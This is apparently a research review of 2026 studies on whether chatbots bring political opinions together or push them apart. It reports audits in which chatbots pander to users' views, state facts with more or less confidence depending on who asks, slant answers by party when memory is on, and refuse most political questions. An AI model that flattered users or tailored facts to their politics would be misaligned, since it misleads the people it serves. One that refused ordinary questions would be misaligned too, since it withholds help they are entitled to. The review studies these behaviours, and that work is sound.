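*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) shows that opinions can lose variety when people do not put them in their own words. On its public platform, AI agents interview users, store notes about their views and then join debates on their behalf, often without the users present. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase.

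Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a system can appear to find agreement among people when most of that agreement comes from the system itself.

People can change their minds without contributing anything. In Walter's second trial, participants moved toward the middle after reading a page of arguments, although the trial had no control group. The ordinary chatbots in DeliberationBench responded to each user's words but did not measurably narrow the gap between American parties. Seeing their own words in the result may help people accept it, but this is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence.

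A direct test would give some groups a statement based on their own opinions and others an equally good statement written for a different group on the same question. None of the seven experiments in the 2024 paper did this. If both statements reduced disagreement equally, an ordinary chatbot might do the same by giving everyone a careful account of what people on each side think. If only the group's own statement worked, a chatbot would first have to bring its users into a shared discussion.

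## Audits of whether different groups get different answers

Unlike an AI mediator, which gives every member of a group the same statement, an ordinary chatbot writes a new answer for each user. To measure how much those answers differ, researchers audit chatbots by asking them the same questions on behalf of different kinds of user and comparing the replies. Two audits from March 2026 appear to contradict each other. Chatbots drew partisans toward moderate positions in one, but shifted their answers toward the user's existing beliefs in the other.

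### The *Financial Times* simulation

According to Language Log, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots talk with simulated users whose opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged conversations toward the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok nudged them toward the centre-right. Simulated hardliners on both sides moved away from the extremes on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

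A week later, a critic in UnHerd (2026) attacked the method. By the critic's account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by averaging the user's first opinion and the chatbot's reply, with 80% of the weight on the opinion and 20% on the reply. That is the weighted-average formula from the first section with *w* fixed at 0.2. If two users hold positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ and get answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

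new gap = 0.8(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.2(*a*₂ − *a*₁)

As the first section showed, the gap shrinks whenever the answers are closer together than the users are. If users at 3 and 7 get tailored answers of 3.5 and 6.5, for example, they end up 3.8 points apart instead of 4. A user at 0 or 10 cannot move outward, because no answer lies beyond the end of the scale. If UnHerd describes the method correctly, the simulation is evidence about what chatbots say to people with different politics, but not about whether anyone changed their mind.

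Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight with a study in *Science*. UnHerd replies that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and does not support a 20% shift for everyone. A lower weight would make the effect smaller but would not reverse it. At 5%, the users in the example would still end up slightly closer together, at 3.95 points apart. UnHerd also says Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, but he writes that the result held after he accounted for it and for differences in which chatbots each party uses.

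Sycophancy is a different problem for the averaging formula. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, agreement made people's views more extreme, whereas under the formula a chatbot that agrees completely with a user leaves that user's views unchanged.

### Personas that try to win the argument

In the second audit, *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology outright.

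*AI Pandering* reports that chatbots converged toward a persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas. The chatbots sometimes went on to encourage real-world action in line with the persona's views.

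These results are compatible with Burn-Murdoch's, because a chatbot can move toward every user and still give answers that are closer together than the users' own views. The 60–90% figure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot moved toward the user, and does not measure how far it moved.

The set-up also made agreement likely. The researchers told each persona to persuade the chatbot, which few people who ask a chatbot about vaccines are trying to do. Each persona judged its own success, ending the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had persuaded the chatbot and another if it thought it could not.

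Some of the personas' opinions were also easy to agree with. The centrist believed that vaccines are broadly safe, and the populist believed that individuals have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with both and still tell both the same thing about vaccine safety. The differences in confidence about identical facts are better evidence of tailoring, because a chatbot's confidence in a fact should not depend on who is asking.

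### Real accounts, with memory on and off

Unlike the two audits above, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) involved real users. Researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension put the same questions to each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

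Asking everything twice let the researchers measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary when a question is repeated, and subtract that variation from the difference that memory made. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05).

ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and both came with memory on. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasized. They were also 3% shorter with memory on and cited government websites slightly less often, according to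 a passage quoted by Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

The results are preliminary. When Princeton's CITP Blog (2026) republished them on November 18, the researchers still warned that the numbers might change as they refined the method and data.

The 0.10 figure is also an average over people whose stored memories may differ greatly. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes gives it little relevant information, while someone who argues with it about politics every night may see a much larger shift. Even with memory off, the model can often see the user's full name and approximate location. Everyone asked questions written by political scientists, so the audit did not measure any effect of the user's own wording.

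Memory seems to have become more important over time. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, to remember personas' political opinions on new accounts. When they stated each of a persona's four opinions ten times, ChatGPT stored nothing. It saved a first note about abortion after eight messages of discussion, but saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights. Once it had stored some opinions, its answers on other subjects mentioned "economy" and "local" more for the conservative persona and "democracy" and "global" more for the liberal one. The study used only three accounts and eight questions, so chance could explain some of this difference. By late 2026, according to the Princeton researchers, ChatGPT was drawing on past conversations even when users had not asked it to remember anything.

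### Who gets an answer at all

A chatbot can also treat groups differently by answering one and refusing the other. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six companies. The simulated user revealed an opinion through several messages of small talk, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10, where a 10 on the abortion question meant that abortion should be legal in all cases. Timoneda counted answers that only described both sides as refusals.

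GPT-5.5 refused to answer questions about abortion only 7% of the time. Its average answer ranged from 4.82 to 8.40 depending on the user, and it offered conservatives a compromise but agreed with liberals. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 refused most users 97% of the time, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives, sometimes a liberal one and sometimes a conservative one. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek and Mistral refused most questions and moved toward the user's view when they did answer.

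An average would hide nearly all of these differences. A model that refuses to answer anyone and a model that tells each side what it wants to hear can both average about 5. Timoneda found similar averages for two versions of Grok that behaved differently. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July, although Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

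The models tailored their answers much less on questions with a settled answer. On climate change, four of the six gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers that averaged less than 0.2 points apart. Grok, the main exception, averaged 9.64 out of 10 when given no information about the user but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time but kept to the scientific consensus when it did answer. All six models condemned Nazism regardless of who asked.

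Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and every model adapted its answer to the user. The models can therefore tailor their answers, but something in their training or instructions restrains them on politics.

The models were also asked about Catalan independence, an issue outside American politics. GPT, Gemma and Mistral behaved much as they had on abortion, but Claude now refused 96% of questions regardless of the user's views. DeepSeek, which had refused most questions about abortion, answered and accommodated most users. Grok leaned toward keeping Catalonia in Spain whatever the user thought. Results on one issue therefore don't reliably predict how a model will handle another.

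### What gives a user's politics away

People who disagree about an issue often use different words for it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on disputed subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked each question in two versions, using, for example, "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the words alone made models that anyone can download switch sides in 16.9% of comparisons, and closed commercial models in 4.2%.

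Answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building a political assumption into the question produced a difference of 1.14 points. The second figure is harder to interpret, because a model that accepts a claim about pressure on public services may not have changed its position on immigration policy. The wording effect is more troubling for the idea of a shared adviser, because it occurs without memory or a user profile and users have no reason to notice it. The Princeton researchers gave everyone the same wording, so they probably measured less than the full difference between the answers that Democrats and Republicans get.

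Language can separate groups even more sharply. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Russian and English speakers who consulted it about the war in Ukraine were hardly getting the same advice.

Audits differ in how openly they reveal the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also supplied short biographies, and the user's stated ideology changed answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. Real users rarely introduce themselves as conservatives, so tests with explicit labels may overstate the effect. But every model Timoneda tested could correctly place users on a scale from conservative to liberal using conversations that contained only opinions on a single issue. This inference did not always change the answers, however. When simulated users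 who had given their views on abortion went on to ask about gun control, only Grok's answers followed those views.

Answers also depend on the length of the conversation. DeepSeek's replies diverged steadily as Timoneda's users revealed more about themselves. By the fourth statement, before anyone had asked a direct question, they averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Timoneda cites other research that found two to three times as much sycophancy after sustained argument as after a direct question. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes similar results for long conversations in which a chatbot stores details about the user. An audit that asks one question in a fresh chat will miss most of this effect. Audits that use many turns of argument, such as Bisbee and colleagues', represent only the most combative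 users.

### Whether chatbots yield more to the left

Chatbots may also accommodate one side more than the other. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) replayed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org to language models and ran about 150,000 further conversations with simulated debaters. Over five turns, the study recorded whether the model accepted the user's argument and whether it switched sides.

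The models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when right-leaning users defended the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The models were more likely to accept the left-wing kind of argument. They also favoured the left when two opponents argued in the same conversation, where a model cannot simply agree with whoever is speaking.

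Elbouanani and colleagues tested four downloadable models from the Qwen and Llama families, not the chatbots most people use. They found that retraining models on 52,304 matched articles from either Wikipedia or xAI's Grokipedia could largely erase the preference or reverse it.

Timoneda cites a contrary finding by Törnberg and Schimmel, in which models accommodated conservatives more than liberals when the prompt stated the user's identity. This finding and that of Elbouanani and colleagues may both be right. A model that starts on the left already agrees with liberals, so it has further to move when it adapts to a conservative. Elbouanani and colleagues adjusted for this initial distance and examined which arguments the model would accept.

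If chatbots adjust their answers to match only one group's views, the groups can still converge, but only the other group's views change. Suppose a chatbot's usual answer on a carbon tax is 6, where higher numbers mean more support. It answers 7 to a supporter at 7, but still answers 6 to an opponent at 3. If each person moves 20% of the way toward the answer they receive, the supporter stays at 7 and the opponent moves to 3.6. The opponent may reasonably come to see the chatbot as hostile.

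### AI judges of slant

Most of these audits used language models to rate at least some of the answers, because rating thousands by hand would take too long. The models' ratings agree fairly well with human ones. In Timoneda's audit, the scores from the two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, correlated at 0.74 with those of a human coder who checked 700 answers, and the two judges gave the same classification in 93.9% of cases. Both judges were also among the models being tested, but the main findings held when Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone.

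A judge might have a political leaning and rate a left-wing answer as neutral. This would distort a measurement of a chatbot's political position, but it matters less for comparisons of the answers different users get. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the right, the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

Sensitivity is a bigger concern in the Princeton audit because each judge saw all four answers to a question side by side. This makes small differences easy to spot, whereas a user sees only one answer. The researchers have not reported whether ordinary readers would notice a shift of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. A slant too small to notice might still influence readers, but none of these audits tested that.

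### Whether tailoring could cancel a common pull

The weighted-average formula gives a simple way to compare these differences with the convergence that a shared adviser might produce. If everyone gets the same answer, the gap between two groups shrinks by *w* times its original size. If the answers differ, it shrinks by *w* times the users' gap minus the answers' gap. The share of the convergence lost to tailoring is therefore

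share lost = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

The weight *w* cancels out, so the dispute over Burn-Murdoch's 20% does not affect this share. A share of 0% means everyone gets the same answer, and a share above 100% means the chatbot moves the groups further apart.

In the Princeton audit, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. If answers to Democrats and Republicans shifted equally in opposite directions, memory would widen the gap between them by about 0.17 points on a scale spanning six points, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Tailoring of this size would cancel about 7% of the convergence for groups at 3 and 7, and nearly 30% for groups only one point apart. The comparison is rough because an answer that favours a party's candidate is not the same as a position on an issue.

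Timoneda's results imply larger losses on abortion. The table assumes the users hold positions of 0 and 10, and includes only answers in which the model took a position. For abortion, it shows each model's lowest and highest averages across kinds of user. For climate change, it shows the averages for strong sceptics and strong believers.

| Model and subject | Lower answer | Higher answer | Share of convergence lost |
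|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, climate change | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3, climate change | 6.78 | 8.35 | 16% |
| Mistral, abortion | 6.65 | 8.35 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 4.82 | 8.40 | 36% |
| Grok 4.3, abortion | 0.07 | 4.05 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, abortion | 0.09 | 8.21 | 81% |

Assuming that users start at 0 and 10 is the most favourable assumption for convergence. If they started at 1 and 9, every loss would be a quarter larger, and DeepSeek would widen the gap slightly. However, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral refused at least three-quarters of the questions about abortion. If users who met a refusal took away a balanced account, the typical difference between answers would be much smaller.

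On this evidence, tailoring answers to different groups would weaken an AI system's tendency to move them all in the same direction, but would seldom cancel it. The effect would be smallest on well-established facts, where most models give everyone much the same answer, and largest on moral questions and in long conversations. The formula may understate the damage because it treats agreement as harmless.

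The choice of chatbot can matter more than the user's politics. On abortion, GPT-5.5's highest average was 8.40 and Grok's was 4.05, counting only the times they answered. That gap is larger than the one between GPT's answers to users with opposing politics. Audits also differ on which way Grok pulls. Burn-Murdoch finds that it pulls towards the centre-right, but in a *Washington Post* test it presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The tests used different questions and possibly different versions of Grok.

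Tailored answers probably don't fully explain why Democrats and Republicans came no closer together after talking with ordinary chatbots in the DeliberationBench experiment. If those chatbots tailored their answers about as much as the audits found GPT-5.5 did on abortion, roughly two-thirds of the convergence expected without tailoring should have remained.

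## What public use on X and Reddit shows

On X, researchers can see what people ask chatbots when no auditor is choosing the questions. Anyone can tag Grok in a reply to a post, and it usually answers in public within minutes. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?" Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar bot on the platform.

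The largest study of these requests is *@Grok Is This True?* by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand. It covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events.

### Two bots with different users

People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of those who asked Perplexity. Both bots are available on X, so the platform's overall mix of users cannot explain both patterns.

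Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same tendency among professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the bots are biased. But it means Republicans often see their own side corrected, even by the bot they prefer.

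When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, their ratings differed less. A Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity about one of these posts would therefore get opposite verdicts about one time in seven.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly lower than the 64.0% rate at which fact-checkers matched one another. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API matched fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another. The posts were evidently hard to judge, since even professionals often disagreed. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a revised version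 of the study with 188 rated posts, in which one model, Grok-3, matched fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and they matched one another 59.3%.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 newer requests to Grok, from January and February 2026, and had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. When the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 52.6% agreement in the 2025 data, because they leave out posts on which either bot was noncommittal. Leaving such posts out of the 2025 figures gives agreement of at most 79% (52.6 out of 66.2), so the bots may not have become much more consistent.

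### What naming Grok does

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, though not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

Grok's name was therefore a source cue. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, researchers told people that ChatGPT favoured the other party, whereas people here already had opinions of Grok. They may have been reacting to Elon Musk, to X or to something Grok had said before. Perplexity may have avoided this reaction because fewer people had an opinion about it, in which case it could lose that advantage as it becomes better known.

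### What people do with a verdict

Nobody has measured how often people on X accept what a bot tells them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 requests from March to May 2025 and the replies to them. It classes 17.8% of requests as attempts to verify something and 12.5% as debate, which includes questions such as "Who is right?" The typical answer had 44 views and no replies, so most answers caused no visible argument.

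In this sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once. Repeat use is probably more common than this suggests, because the researchers sampled answers, and someone who asked ten times might appear only once. People who appeared more than once used Grok more often for debate (18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for other users) and less often for verification (15%, compared with 20.2%). Frequent users may be bringing Grok into arguments they are already having.

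In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok and found that its posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. This may be because some readers accepted Grok's answer and others saw little point in arguing with a machine.

People who tag Grok may also escape some abuse. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people made in their own words with 50 that relied on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections in people's own words had drawn a personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections had. The comparison may not be fair, because the study included only corrections that had received a reply, and a post that tags Grok normally gets one from Grok itself. Some of the Grok corrections may have drawn no attacks because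 no other person answered them.

When people do argue with Grok, they sometimes move from questioning a fact to questioning its source. In one conversation that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, then about mercury in the body, and finally whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Grok had cited, was reliable. In another, a user pressed Grok on why X had blocked opposition accounts in Turkey if it thought the government's demands might be political. A third user asked Grok to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates. Grok gave Peter Obi a narrow edge, and another user wrote that anyone who could not appreciate "this" was an enemy of the nation. The researchers picked these exchanges as illustrations and did not count how often similar ones occur.

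Asking an AI system the same question again can produce a different answer. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, someone posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Grok replied to the uploader that the video was probably fabricated. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and that its 312 answers sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Before X attached a correction to the post, 31% of the answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If the answers were independent, someone who asked three times had about a 67% chance of getting at least one of these answers. But most of the people who asked had probably not seen the earlier answers, so the 353 requests don't show how many people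 rejected an answer and asked again.

People also consult a second bot. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes users citing answers from both Grok and ChatGPT to dispute the pictures. PolitiFact found that the bots were wrong. Agreement between two bots can therefore make a false claim look better supported than it is.

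In the war that began in February 2026, accounts that supported Iran's government spread AI-made images of military success, and its opponents spread images of a collapsing state. After a missile killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in Minab, some posts claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok's answers often cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site that had traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), from the organisation behind Factnameh, counted 560 such mentions in 17 languages by April 8. Opposing camps could therefore have met the same evidence through Grok, but the count doesn't measure whether either camp believed it.

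Researchers have measured three signs of conflict over these bots: supporters of different parties favour different bots, they react differently to Grok's name, and the bots often disagree. The evidence that people press Grok, ask it again or use its answers against opponents is anecdotal. None of this amounts to an interpretive faction like Luther's or Zwingli's followers, who defined themselves by how they read the same sentence. To find one, researchers would have to compare what each party's supporters say a single Grok verdict means. Grok's answers leave room for such disputes, since only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link.

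### A possible loss for Community Notes

Grok may be displacing Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to posts on X. A correction becomes visible only if contributors who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how the system would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but do not claim that Grok caused it.

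Grok is much faster than the notes. In Wack and Warren's sample, it typically answered within a minute, while the typical visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a visible note. But Grok also relies on the notes. Under the airport video, Grok began citing the correction within a minute of the correction's earliest known appearance, and its answers became more accurate. If volunteers stop writing notes because Grok is quicker, Grok will have fewer notes to draw on.

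### ChatGPT and political arguments on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured how comments changed between the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the three months after. They then used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change over the same months a year earlier to remove any shift that happens every winter.

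The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress. For example, "gun violence" counts as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" as a Republican one. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors became 0.003 points more liberal and those by conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 points more conservative. These shifts are tiny on a two-point scale, but most comments score so close to zero that 0.003 would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

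Comments also became slightly more civil. Toxicity, a model's estimate of the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 against an average of 0.173, or roughly 1%. A measure of hostility, based on how closely a comment's words resemble "hate", fell by a similar proportion. Both are based on wording, so they measure affective polarization only indirectly, because people can politely express a strong dislike of the other party.

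Wang and colleagues had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they looked for signs of it in the text. They counted words and passive verbs, since AI text tends to have more of both. They also measured how easily an older model, GPT-2, could predict the text, and ran a detector that OpenAI had released around the same time as GPT-2. To study replies, they labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that the detector rated least likely to be human-written.

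This label is very loose. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although about three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. A 30% cutoff would label some comments "AI-assisted" even in a sample from 2010. Wang and colleagues answer that errors about single comments average out over millions, and that their main results do not use the label. Averaging removes random errors, but it would not remove a detector's consistent tendency to mistake polished human writing for AI.

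Wang and colleagues' explanation is that AI-assisted replies echo the posts they answer. They measured how far each reply departed from its author's usual slant in the direction of the original post. Replies labelled AI-assisted moved further than the rest. Liberals sounded more liberal when answering liberals and more moderate when answering conservatives. The first effect was stronger, so the two sides moved apart overall. The researchers see this echoing as a form of sycophancy.

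However, the slant score is based on vocabulary, so it cannot distinguish agreement from repetition. A reply that attacks a post about "illegal immigrants" and repeats the phrase would score as closer to the post. If AI-assisted replies repeat a post's wording more often than replies written without AI, they would seem to share its politics even when they argue against it.

Some evidence points to ChatGPT as the cause. When the researchers tested false release dates a year, six months or three weeks earlier, they found no similar polarization. Less active authors, whose writing showed stronger signs of AI use, also moved further apart than active authors did. Among liberals, the less active authors shifted about four times as much.

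But everyone on Reddit gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, so the study has no comparison group without access. The design assumes that, without ChatGPT, the winter of 2022–23 would have resembled the previous one, although only the later winter followed a midterm election. That winter also included a criminal referral of Donald Trump in December and a fight over the House speakership in January. Testing earlier dates cannot rule out the effects of later events. The shift in slant also appeared immediately, whereas an effect of AI writing should have grown as more people started using ChatGPT.

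The civility result is harder still to attribute to ChatGPT. Comments labelled human also became more civil, and the improvement was clearest among active authors, who showed few signs of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, but it is at least as plausible that something else made the forum more civil that winter. The study is good evidence that the language of r/politics changed, but only suggestive evidence that ChatGPT changed it. Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured what people posted, which may have changed without a change in beliefs.

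### Private chats and silent readers

Most people who consult a chatbot do so in private. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than Grok, and even Grok's users can talk to it without posting on X. People who ask in public have an audience, and some are performing for it. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort public requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. They also note that some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted. In private, users have no audience to impress and can admit a mistake without public embarrassment, but they can also coax the chatbot into agreeing with them without anyone objecting.

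Public data also exclude people who read but never post. The fake airport video had more than 6.8 million views and drew 353 requests to Grok, or about one for every 19,000 views. The people who asked Grok may have been unusually suspicious, unusually partisan or more active. The survey experiment by Renault and colleagues comes closest to studying such readers, because its participants read fact-checks they had not requested.

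Even complete chat logs would not show whether people believed the answers. Researchers would need to survey the same users before and after the chats, and ask which party they support. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, volunteers let researchers run tests through their own accounts. A study could also ask volunteers to share their ordinary conversations, and track their opinions over several months.

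## Whether groups are moving to rival chatbots

The argument that chatbots bring views together depends on opposed groups consulting the same ones. On X, Republicans and Democrats already favour different bots for fact-checks. This is *political sorting*, in which members of different political groups choose different AI systems. If it spreads to private use and the rival systems give different answers, the groups will no longer share a common source of advice.

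### Which chatbots each party uses

So far, most Americans who use chatbots use the same one, ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. According to Pew Research Center, 44% of all adults used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of those people were Republicans, about three-quarters of Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. However, some of them might ask ChatGPT for recipes and another chatbot about politics.

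A newer survey compares the parties chatbot by chatbot, but it measures familiarity, not use. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI?* (2026) gives the share of each party that is very or extremely familiar with each product:

| Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini | 37% | 38% |
| Copilot | 25% | 26% |
| Claude | 19% | 19% |
| Grok | 15% | 18% |

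The three-point difference for Grok is weak evidence of sorting. Familiarity with ChatGPT ranged from 26% to 55% depending on which panel of volunteers respondents came from, so the choice of panel affected the results far more than party did.

People also bring their political questions mostly to ChatGPT. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that ChatGPT handled 70–85% of prompts about the parties or the midterms in the company's data.

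Campaign professionals are much more divided. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 82% of the Democrats favoured Claude and 74% of the Republicans favoured ChatGPT. About 45% of the Republicans used Grok, compared with 4% of the Democrats. The percentages imply only about 30 people from each party, so the 4% is probably one person. People who work in politics are also unusually likely to know about the companies' quarrels with politicians, so their divide may be an early example of a wider trend or may stay exceptional.

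People who leave ChatGPT for a rival can get worse information. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested what chatbots told Americans about how to vote. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Republican who switched to Grok and a Democrat who switched to Claude would both have gotten accurate and complete answers less often, at least with these versions.

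Differences in AI use between parties' supporters may not reflect political choices. *The Politics of AI* reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics. In Britain, Labour supporters are the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. That could also reflect their age or jobs, and the poll's headline figures do not distinguish between assistants.

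### What each party thinks of the companies

Republicans and Democrats differ more about the companies than about the products. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of well-known American brands, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reports. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which first entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026). The small gap is surprising because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

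Republicans have become friendlier to AI in general. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in October that they viewed AI more favourably than Americans as a whole. But they also tend to see chatbots' answers, especially OpenAI's, as slanted to the left. A company's reputation can depend on jobs, data centres or its dealings with the president, so it is a poor indicator of whether people trust its chatbot on a topic such as abortion.

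If reputation drove people's choices, Democrats would be the ones leaving ChatGPT, but the familiarity figures show no sign of this in the general public. People often use products from companies they dislike, particularly when the product is free and already has their history.

### Chatbots built for conservatives

Conservative social media companies have built rival chatbots. Gab, a network popular with the far right, offers Arya, and Donald Trump's Truth Social offers Truth Search. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes autumn 2025 tests of both, along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. The researchers gave each chatbot two political quizzes, asked every question three times in new conversations, and scored the most common answer.

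Arya's answers to Pew's quiz put it in the most conservative category, "faith and flag conservative". It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, whereas nearly every other chatbot rated both at 50 or declined to rate them. But its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

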